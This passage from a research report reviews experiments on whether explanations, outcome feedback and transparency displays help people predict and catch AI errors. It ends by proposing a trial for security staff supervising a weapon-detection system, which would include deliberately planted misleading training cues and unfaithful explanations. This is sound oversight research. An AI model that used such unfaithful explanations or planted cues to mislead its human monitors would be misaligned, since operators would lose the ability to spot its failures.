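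Part of the benefit of practice was fairly shallow, because the question never changed and people could improve just by learning the answer Vicki gave most often. But always predicting that answer would have scored only 31%, so those who reached 51% had also learned how Vicki's answers varied with the photograph. In the other task, some people may have learned only how often Vicki got their question right.

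The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from explanations, because it spread 280 people over at least ten groups. The effect of practice was large enough to detect even with groups that small.

The heatmaps did contain some information about Vicki's failures. A program trained on the questions and one kind of heatmap was correct 73% of the time in predicting whether Vicki would be right, compared with 65% for a program that used ordinary image features instead of the heatmap. People apparently could not extract that information by eye. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

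A later study, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), had results more favourable to explanations. It asked people to rank how well a model handled four kinds of question: actions, objects, attributes such as colour, and counting. Everyone saw the model's top answers to 100 questions, and half also saw heatmaps. A correlation of 1 would mean people's rankings matched the model's real strengths perfectly.

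With one model, heatmaps raised the final correlation from 0.61 to 0.92. With an older model, they raised it from 0.76 to 0.81, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who saw the heatmaps for the older model seemed to learn faster at the start. Explanations may sometimes help people learn sooner what they would have learned from experience anyway.

Each group had only ten people, so one or two quick learners could have affected the results considerably. Ranking four broad categories is also much easier than predicting a particular failure. Still, it is useful for an operator to know that a system counts badly, and these people learned that from experience and explanations together.

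### When people find out whether they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that explanations work best when combined with outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each case. They reanalysed the 74 studies pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues. The figures below compare people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, in standard deviations. A positive figure means that the combination did better.

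| Studies | Results pooled | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The loss with explanations alone is fairly clear. The gain with explanations and feedback is tentative, since its interval includes zero. The difference between these two effects is better supported, since Berger and colleagues put the chance that it is positive at 97%. In studies without explanations, they found no good evidence that feedback mattered.

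Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve results only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. That is plausible, because someone who sees a heatmap and then the right answer can learn which heatmaps tend to accompany mistakes. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned people to receive it or not. The result is therefore a correlation across studies that may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, but they could not account for differences that nobody had recorded.

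Daehwan Ahn and others tested both interpretability and outcome feedback in a 2024 experiment. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports that each had only a modest effect on performance. Experiments that deliberately vary feedback may therefore find a smaller difference than the reanalysis did.

The reanalysis also measures average performance, not how many errors people caught. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals. This habit could also lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

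Even so, the reanalysis shows a weakness in much of the evidence against explanations. The typical study lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. If explanations work mainly as training, as the National Academies committee believes, these studies gave them little chance to help. They gave familiarity little chance to help either, because 30 cases are too few for anyone to get to know a system well.

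Real operators often get poor feedback too. A security officer who checks everyone the system flags will soon learn what its false alarms look like, but may never find out that it missed an armed man if nothing happens. After a year, the officer could be very good at predicting false alarms and no better than a newcomer at predicting misses, yet feel equally experienced in both. Experience can therefore also create false security, particularly about errors the operator never discovers.

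### Predicting an AI and predicting a person

The dog analogy assumes that people can learn to read an AI system roughly as they read an animal. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested the related question of whether people can predict an AI as well as they can predict another person. They used a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. After playing 30 rounds, 119 students watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landing attempts, 20 by an AI and 20 by a person, and guessed whether each would succeed. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the person succeeded equally often.

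Students who knew who was flying predicted 65.9% of the person's failures but only 54.2% of the AI's, and they also predicted the person's successes better. The gap was similar among students who did not know who was flying, so it probably came from the way the AI flew. People usually tried to steady the ship above the landing area before bringing it down. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground between them, which must have looked like a failed landing to anyone expecting it to land the way a person would.

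About 60% of the landings succeeded, so a student who always predicted success would have been right that often. Students who knew whether the AI or the person was flying were right about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the person, averaged over successes and failures. Watching most of the AI's flight therefore gave them no advantage over always predicting success.

The students did not notice that the AI was harder to predict. They gave similar estimates of their own accuracy for both pilots, which were close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the person. On average they were not overconfident about the AI, but students who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions without being more accurate. This fits Schuff and colleagues' suspicion that people mistake their understanding of a task for an understanding of the system that performs it, and it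 suggests that a skilled pilot would not necessarily be a good judge of an AI pilot.

This somewhat weakens the dog analogy, because it suggests that people predict others' behavior partly by assuming that others will act as they would. That assumption works less well for software that has found its own way of landing.

Unlike a handler, the students in the experiment had no experience of this AI, though they had practised flying, and they received no feedback on their predictions. Someone who had watched several hundred of its landings to the end would know that the slide was normal, and might notice what a bad slide looked like. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people could learn some of Vicki's quirks from 50 examples with feedback. Together, the two experiments suggest that newcomers have poor instincts about an AI but can improve quickly if they see the outcomes.

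### Telling operators about a system's weaknesses

Experience teaches people about common failures much faster than about rare ones. Vicki was wrong about 42% of the time, so someone who saw 50 examples would see about 21 mistakes. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no mistakes at all in 50 examples is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

and an operator would need about 2,100 examples to see 21 mistakes. Few operators could learn such a system's weaknesses quickly on their own. Its makers could instead test it on many thousands of cases and tell operators what it tends to get wrong. Such an explanation covers the system's weaknesses in general instead of a single output.

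There is some evidence that explaining an AI's weaknesses helps. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and others in which doing so improved performance in a dynamic control task, where conditions keep changing while people work.

Behzad and colleagues tried to automate such explanations. Their AI predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and was right 80% of the time. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict when the AI would be wrong. They could have used the tree to show people which kinds of case the AI was likely to get wrong and why. But they worried that this would be too much information, so they showed only how accurate the AI had been for similar individuals.

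The study had 272 participants in five groups, and everyone received feedback after each decision.

| Help from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction, with a note that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its prediction and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Its prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI, and slightly better than the AI alone. But the tree was not clearly better than the AI's ordinary confidence score, which is much easier to produce. People who saw the accuracy for similar individuals also did not report understanding the AI better than other groups did. The display showed them that a particular prediction was doubtful but not what made such cases doubtful, so it did little to help them anticipate the next one.

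The figures could also mislead. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a figure below 80%, which correctly suggested caution, and half with a figure above 80%. People who saw confidence scores or the accuracy for similar individuals were less likely than people who saw only the prediction to follow wrong predictions with low figures, but more likely to follow wrong predictions with high ones. A warning system can therefore create false security when it fails to warn, and this one was likely to fail often because the tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the AI was right.

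Showing people that an AI has weaknesses does not necessarily teach them where those weaknesses are. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words behind its answers. Between two sets of reviews, most of them looked for faults in eight of the AI's answers and explanations and received feedback on each. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to trust the AI.

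Instead, participants' accuracy fell from 67% before the exercise to 63% after it. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 61% of the time, down from 64%. The changes in these two rates could be due to chance, but the exercise seems to have made people ignore more good advice, and there is no sign that it helped them resist bad advice.

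The design of the exercise may explain the poor result. The AI was wrong in four of the eight examples, but only a fifth of the time in the main task. Participants across the study already underestimated the AI, believing it was right less than 60% of the time, and showing them so many mistakes was a poor way to correct that. An armed force that trained handlers only on a system's most dramatic failures could also lead them to underestimate it. Handlers need to see failures to learn to recognise them, but they also need to know how often they happen.

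### Effects on people's own knowledge

Critics also worry that explanations weaken people's existing knowledge. People can learn about the task as well as the system from an explanation. If the explanation is wrong, they may learn something false, even when the AI's answer is right.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people, who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with or without help from GPT-4o, then six more alone, and finally described each style in their own words. The AI's answers were always right, but one group received explanations that linked features visible in the photograph to the wrong style.

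| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct alone, before | Correct with help | Correct alone, after | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answers and correct explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers and incorrect explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had read incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers, but not significantly worse than people who had received no help. The incorrect explanations may therefore have mainly kept people from learning, rather than damaging what they already knew.

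The effect of incorrect explanations on people's ability to classify buildings alone is much less certain. In a 2024 preprint of the same study, also called *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues concluded that incorrect explanations had reduced this ability. The comparison with correct explanations was significant only before they corrected for multiple comparisons. In the journal version, they accept that the data do not support the conclusion. All three groups that had help got better at classifying buildings alone, including the group with incorrect explanations.

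People learned as much from twelve reliable answers alone as from twelve reliable answers with correct explanations. Both groups improved by about 14 percentage points. The group that saw correct explanations scored highest afterwards, but it had also started highest. This agrees with Chandrasekaran and colleagues' finding that people learned from examples and feedback but not from heatmaps, although people in this study were learning about buildings rather than how the AI behaved.

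The false lessons could still matter when the AI makes a mistake. A trainee who learned wrong reasons from an AI that is usually right may seem to do well until then, but may have only those reasons for judging the AI's wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues did not test this, because their AI made no mistakes.

None of these studies tests Wood's fear that explanations will displace a handler's sense of when a particular system is about to fail. Testing it would require participants who already had that sense, and none of the participants had worked with the system before. Other studies, such as a 2025 study of doctors performing colonoscopies, suggest that people may lose skill when they rely on AI assistance in general, but they cannot show whether explanations make the loss larger or smaller.

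## What experiments with human–machine teams have found

In most of the experiments so far, an AI system gave an answer and a person then judged it. A robot or drone, however, keeps acting while its operator thinks, so the operator has to know what it is doing now, notice when its plan no longer suits the situation, and predict what it will do over the next few minutes. Researchers who study these human–machine teams mostly test live displays, and their results have been more encouraging than those for explanations of single outputs.

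### Three levels of transparency

These experiments rely on Endsley's idea of situation awareness. To measure it, researchers often pause a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask factual questions. A drone operator might have to say where the drone is, why it has turned north and where it will be in two minutes.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-level model of what a display should show about an agent, a system that pursues goals with some independence. The first level covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. The second adds its reasons, including the constraints it considered. The third adds what it predicts will happen, how likely its plan is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

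For the drone, the first level might be a line on a map leading north to a harbour. The second might be a note that fog has closed the southern route. The third might be an estimate that the drone will arrive in twelve minutes with a third of its fuel left. Only the second is an explanation in the usual sense, while the other two give operators facts they would otherwise have to infer.

### Choosing between plans

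The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on military missions. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight.

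*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the displays. The simplest showed only the basic plans. The second added the factors behind the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a chart with wedges of different sizes. The third also showed the agent's uncertainty, for example about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

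| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Bhaskara gives the percentages for the two fuller displays. The percentages for the simplest display are calculated from the gains the National Academies committee quotes, and the last column is calculated from the five right and three wrong recommendations. Someone who always accepted Plan A would have chosen correctly 62.5% of the time.

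Giving reasons led people to accept more of the good plans and fewer of the bad ones, which few of the experiments on single outputs found. Adding information about uncertainty barely changed how often people accepted good plans, but it cut their acceptance of bad ones from 33% to 19%. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

The agent made mistakes because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants had received that information in messages, so they could catch the mistakes. For example, if a message said the commander wanted a quiet approach, an operator who saw that the agent had chosen a boat for its speed could spot the conflict at once. The agent's reasons, much like the highlighted path in the maze experiments, gave people something to compare with what they already knew.

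A follow-up by Stowers and others separated predictions from uncertainty. Chen and colleagues report that people again performed best with the fullest display and without extra workload, but took longer to respond. They also describe an experiment by Helldin and others in which information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. A delay of a few seconds may matter a great deal to someone monitoring a weapon.

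### When another detail makes things worse

One series of experiments used an agent called RoboLeader, which recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and how long ago the report had arrived.

In the first experiment, people knew little about the alternative route. Seeing RoboLeader's reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. People who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason, but they reported more trust in RoboLeader than people who saw the reason alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the age of the report was hard to interpret. An hour-old report of fog could mean that the road is now clear or that the fog has spread.

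In the second experiment, people had information about both routes, and showing them reasons no longer helped overall. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when they saw reasons, though the two groups were equally complacent without them. An armed force that tested such a display only on its most vigilant operators could easily miss this difference.

Another project tested a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Icons on its display showed its plan, the main reason for the plan, and its predicted use of time and resources. People were better at answering questions about what would happen to the robot next when the display included these predictions than when it showed only plans and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. An earlier experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous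 Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), found no significant difference in awareness between levels of transparency.

The improvement is useful, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. The display had already shown the predicted outcomes, so people could answer some questions by remembering the icons. They might have been no better at predicting what the robot would do when its own forecast was wrong.

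### What reviews have found

For *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched two decades of research and found 17 suitable experiments, the oldest from 2014. They sorted the experiments by the person's task.

| Person's task | Experiments | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Usually better decisions, no added workload, mixed effects on speed |
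| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Usually better awareness and performance, with exceptions |
| Only watch | 6 | No clear pattern, and little data on performance |

The weak results from watching tasks matter for operators on the loop, who may spend hours without having to act. But watching was the participants' only task, so the experiments could hardly measure whether they would have stepped in at the right moment.

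The review also includes a study in which airline pilots chose alternative landing sites with help from an automated planner. When the planner was more transparent, the pilots did less to verify its proposals. They may have saved time by getting the facts they needed from the display, or they may have checked too little, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of checks alone.

Some of the most realistic evidence comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the researchers added information about automatic actions to the operators' displays, some of it beside the relevant equipment. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when they heard spoken messages about what equipment had failed and why.

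In the third, a plant-wide agent ran a cold start-up by itself, and separate screens showed its past and current activities. These screens did not improve the operators' awareness or reduce their workload, and the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention away. Where information appears may matter as much as its content. On the *Vincennes*, too, officers had to look away from the main screens to find the altitude.

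Seventeen experiments with different tasks and measures don't support a precise estimate of transparency's effect on performance, and attempts to pool such studies statistically have not settled whether it helps on average. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between better situation awareness and better performance. This supports the idea that awareness improves performance, but skilled people may simply have both better awareness and better results. The finding also doesn't show that a display which raises awareness will raise performance by a similar amount.

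Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and performance in this setting but not mental workload.

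### Building a house with a robot

A person who understands a robot better does not necessarily work better with it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* with two experiments in the video game Minecraft. A human and a robot worked together on a four-level house made of 89 pieces. The robot could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the human could build. They could not talk to each other but could leave materials in a shared chest.

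The robot used one decision tree to infer what the human was doing and a second to choose its own next action based on that inference. Each tree had only four possible results, but the second tree changed as work on the house progressed.

The researchers compared three displays, and people could see the robot's view of the game in all of them. The first gave no explanation. The second, a status explanation, gave the current result of each tree in a short phrase, for example that the robot was collecting stone. The third drew the trees themselves and highlighted the branches in use, so it might also show that the robot would switch to wood once the chest held enough stone. Because the trees were the robot's actual program, the explanations were completely faithful.

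In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the game stopped and they answered multiple-choice questions. Explanations made no difference to how well people knew the current state of the game, which they could see for themselves. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand how the robot made decisions. Only the trees improved their answers about what the robot would do next and what it would do if circumstances changed. These questions are similar to the forward and counterfactual tests that researchers use for single outputs.

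The second experiment used 30 other people, all of whom had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each built the house alone, then once with the robot under each display. The solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Status explanation | Faster than with no explanation | Slower with explanations overall |
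| Decision trees | No faster than with no explanation, and slower than with status | Slower with explanations overall |
| Seeing the robot's inference about the human as well as its choice of action | No detectable difference | Slower than seeing only its choice of action |

The display that best helped people predict the robot in the first experiment did not help anyone build faster in the second. Paleja and colleagues think reading the trees took up too much of novices' attention. They suggest that experts already had a fair idea of what a cooperative partner would do, so reading the explanations took time and added little to what they knew.

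Nevertheless, both novices and experts rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they had the trees than when they had no explanations.

The experts were experienced at Minecraft, not with this robot, as a handler would be, so the result supports Wood's preference for experience over explanation less than it seems to. The groups were also small, and the researchers divided people into experts and novices only after seeing their solo times. More importantly for supervision, the experiment measured speed with a robot designed to cooperate well. An explanation that normally slows an expert by two minutes might still be worthwhile if it exposed a dangerous fault, but participants had no chance to find one with this robot.

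### Reviewing what the agent did

If explanations compete with the task for attention, operators could study them afterwards. The US Army developed the after-action review to help soldiers work out what happened in an exercise, why it happened and what to change. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues adapted it for AI systems in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022).

In one study, the 65 participants had experience of strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent lose a battle game based on StarCraft II and looked for problems in its reasoning. The game paused twice, and each time a diagram showed some of the moves the agent had considered, the situations it predicted would follow and its estimated chance of winning.

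The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that it would face two enemy units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy had only one building that made them and each building could make only one per round. In another, a base regained health, which the rules did not allow. A player could recognise these mistakes without knowing how a neural network works.

All participants saw the same diagrams, and about half also followed a review procedure. This group wrote down what the agent had done, why they thought it did so and what they would change. They then worked through the diagram one row at a time, answering similar questions about each problem and labelling it if they wished. The others said only what the agent had done and searched the diagram as they liked.

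| | Without review procedure | With review procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Recall (score for finding the ten known faults, out of 1) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Precision (share of reports that matched known faults, with partial credit) | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The procedure nearly tripled the recall score. Precision also rose, so people were not reporting problems indiscriminately. Khanna and colleagues say that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability when an event is fairly common.

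Even with the procedure, people missed most of the faults, and most of their reports did not match a known fault. They also had advantages that operators lack. The researchers told them in advance that the agent would lose, gave them up to 40 minutes at each stopping point and made some faults more obvious. The review group also spent longer on the task, which may account for part of its success.

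The experiment shows that what people do with an explanation can matter a great deal. It doesn't show that the explanation was necessary, because nobody did the review without one. It also makes the National Academies committee's idea of explanation as training more concrete. A drone crew that found an impossible prediction during a debriefing could watch for similar ones on the next mission, though Khanna and colleagues did not test whether people could use what they found this way.

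### Why these results look better

Transparency displays usually show much more than the AI's reasons. Mercado's participants also saw the vehicles' speeds and capabilities, which would have helped them choose a plan even without an agent's recommendation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from better information about the task. Zhang and colleagues recommended that kind of help for hard decisions, and it doesn't require operators to understand the AI.

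Plans also show operators what a system is about to do. When a display marks where a drone will fly next, its operator can compare the route with a map and object before the drone sets off. If the display is correct, the operator can anticipate the drone's next action while understanding almost nothing about how it chose the route. With a heatmap on a past image, the security officer still has to guess how the system will treat new images.

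The displays in these experiments were also unusually trustworthy. According to Bhaskara, the information supporting Mercado's agent was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. In the Minecraft experiment, the decision trees showed the rules the robot actually followed. Neither experiment shows what happens when an explanation is plausible but false, which is the danger with large neural networks and language models.

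Information about uncertainty has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the system reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The National Academies committee calls for research on how to show people that a system is near the limits of its competence, especially when the system cannot detect this itself. If a drone misidentifies a fishing boat as a patrol boat and reports complete confidence, its display will reassure the operator when they need a warning.

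### What the experiments leave out

Few of these participants resembled the operators who will do the work. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise, usually students or members of the public. Four used people with expertise, but in two of those the experts were ordinary drivers. Mercado's participants and the Minecraft players also worked without human teammates. On the *Vincennes*, the false report of a descent passed from one person to another, and an experiment with a single operator cannot reproduce that kind of failure.

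The participants also had little time to get to know the systems. The Minecraft players built the house with the robot three times, and Khanna's sessions lasted two hours. Nobody had worked with a system for months, so these experiments don't test Wood's fear about handlers either.

Mercado's agent failed far too often to test how people supervise one that rarely fails. It was wrong in nine of each person's 24 missions, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Human-factors researchers have long warned that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when to intervene. A display that works well when a third of the recommendations are wrong may not keep people attentive when hardly any are.

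Evidence on time pressure is also lacking. The RoboLeader experiments deliberately kept people busy, but Bhaskara concluded in a review that researchers still needed to test whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits of transparency. Chen and others have suggested that someone in a hurry may need only the agent's plan and its predicted result, without the reasons. Nobody had tested this at the time of Bhaskara's review.

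Above all, none of these experiments asked people to predict, before a mission began, the conditions in which the agent would go wrong. Mercado's participants rejected bad plans before the vehicles carried them out, which could prevent real harm, but the agent had already made its mistake. The Minecraft questions tested whether people could predict a robot's next action, but not whether they could tell when that action would be wrong. Khanna's experiment had participants predict the agent's next move at each stopping point, but only to get them thinking about its reasoning.

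## How to design a study that would settle the dispute

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to ask operators when a system will fail, then record how many failures they catch and how many they expected to catch. But *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI included any evaluation by people. Many of the studies that do involve people are small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 21 quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants.

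### Faults in earlier studies

Researchers often measure something easier than supervision and hope the result carries over. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most experiments on oversight as artificial checking tasks that measure proxies for the outcome that matters. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed how this can go wrong. They used photographs of meals and an AI that judged whether each meal exceeded a certain fat content. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed four similar meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

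| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this form when predicting the AI | 38% | 62% |
| Preferred this form when judging the meals | 63% | 37% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

A developer who looked only at predictions would have concluded that the two forms of explanation were equally good. The people judging meals preferred the list of ingredients, although they caught more errors when the explanation showed similar meals. But people saw the explanation while they were predicting the AI's answer, so they were interpreting the explanation more than anticipating what the AI would do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that being able to anticipate an AI's answers is useless for catching its errors.

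Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as did most of the people who had predicted the AI's answers. The researchers suspect that talking made the 11 participants think harder about the explanations. Asking operators for forecasts could have the same effect, so a good trial has to check for it.

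Long, repetitive sessions are another possible fault. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 people work out the professions described in 50 biographies. They arranged the biographies in ten blocks of five, each with one AI error, to track overreliance over time. Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, except among people who worked in short sessions without explanations. Splitting the work into short sessions made no clear difference overall, and participants found so many sessions annoying. The study was too small to show whether people were getting bored or coming to trust the AI. Real supervision is often boring too, so researchers should measure how overreliance changes over time instead of trying to remove the change.

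Participants also need enough information to make good decisions. For example, an operator can't know how suspicious to be of a system without knowing whether it fails once in 5 cases or once in 500. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 of them had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

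### Three displays and two histories

A better trial could use the security officer's task. An image-recognition system would judge whether people at a gate were carrying weapons, and it would be wrong in 2% of cases. The participants would be security staff, assigned at random to one of three displays:

- **No explanation:** only the system's output.
- **Real explanation:** a sentence naming what the system relied on, such as a dark, narrow object in the right hand.
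- **Empty explanation:** a sentence of equal length with no information, such as "The system flagged this person because the image met its criteria for a threat."

The closest precedent is a chess experiment by Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. People practised puzzles with recommended moves and either no explanations, empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous") or real ones that named the tactic. They then solved more puzzles without help. Scores rose by 2% in the group given real explanations, but fell by 7% in the group given none and by 21% in the group given empty ones. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

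Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in test scores between real explanations and none. They also excluded attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of errors, which removed 163 of the 371 attempts at the test puzzles. If the type of explanation affected who gave up, the scores from the remaining attempts could be misleading. A new trial should therefore count every case, including those where the operator gives up.

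The empty sentences also need careful wording. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Empty sentences that sound silly might therefore lower confidence, which would make the real explanations look more reassuring than they are. Researchers should first check that people find the real and empty sentences equally natural.

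Half the operators with each display would first practise on 1,000 of the system's cases, learning the right answer after each one and seeing about 20 failures. The other half would be newcomers, who would do the same amount of practice with a different system. Both groups would then be equally practised at judging the pictures, but only the first would know how this system tends to behave. This would also test Wood's warning that experience with one system may not transfer to another that looks similar.

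The trained operators would do their first 500 practice cases without explanations and the rest with their assigned display. Earlier studies rarely gave feedback, and this arrangement would let operators use explanations and feedback together. Failures should be as rare in practice as in the test, because training and feedback can change how common rare cases seem even if their real frequency stays the same (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026).

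Working through a thousand cases would not turn anyone into a handler. Researchers could later repeat the trial with people who had used one system for a year, again assigning displays at random. But they couldn't randomly assign the year of experience, so they would learn more about how explanations affect handlers than about how people become handlers.

### What each operator would do

For each case, the operator would first see only the picture from the gate and state the probability that the system would get it wrong. The operator would then see the system's output with the assigned display and either accept the output or intervene. Because the operator would make each forecast before seeing the output, any improvement in the forecasts would have to come from what the operator had learned from earlier cases.

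A random half of each group would make no forecasts until the end of the trial. If they caught fewer errors than the others, researchers would know that making forecasts had made people more alert.

Operators would know that the system failed in 2% of cases and what each mistake would cost them. Suppose they lost $2 for each failure they missed and 10 cents for each needless intervention. They should then intervene whenever the chance of failure was above

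0.10 / (2.00 + 0.10) ≈ 4.8%

Someone who knew only the 2% failure rate should therefore accept everything, which would cost $8 over 200 cases. Someone who knew the system well enough to catch half the failures, while intervening needlessly in 5% of the other cases, would lose about $5, a saving of about $3.

Before running the study, researchers should also check that an explanation could help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a system's input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can help real people only by making that information easier to use. Researchers should therefore compare the best decisions possible with the pictures to the best possible without them. If the system failed at random, the two would hardly differ, and even a perfect explanation would seem useless.

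The trial would have five stages:

| Stage | Cases | Failures | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 200 | 4 | Forecasts and decisions in familiar conditions |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 100 | 2 | Whether lessons still apply in rain, at dusk or with a new camera angle |
| Unfaithful explanations | 100 | 2 | Whether plausible but false reasons mislead operators |
| Explanations withdrawn | 100 | 2 | What operators can do without explanations |
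| Final quiz | 40 | 20 | Whether operators can tell which pictures the system will get wrong |

To tell which explanations were unfaithful, the researchers would need to know what the system relied on. They could plant a misleading cue in its training pictures, as Adebayo and colleagues did. For example, they could train it to associate wet ground with weapons. When wet ground then caused a false alarm, a faithful explanation would mention the ground, while an unfaithful one would mention something in the person's hand. Only half the operators with real explanations would see unfaithful ones. The other half would see only faithful ones, which would let the researchers measure the effect of losing them.

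Making the system fail more often would make the study cheaper, but it would also change how people behaved. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding displays that contained a T, with feedback, made people better at finding the other Ts. Further experiments suggested that the added displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit was limited for targets unlike the added ones. A trial with frequent failures could therefore make supervision look more effective than it would be in normal use. The final quiz can include many failures because by then the operators have no more decisions to make.

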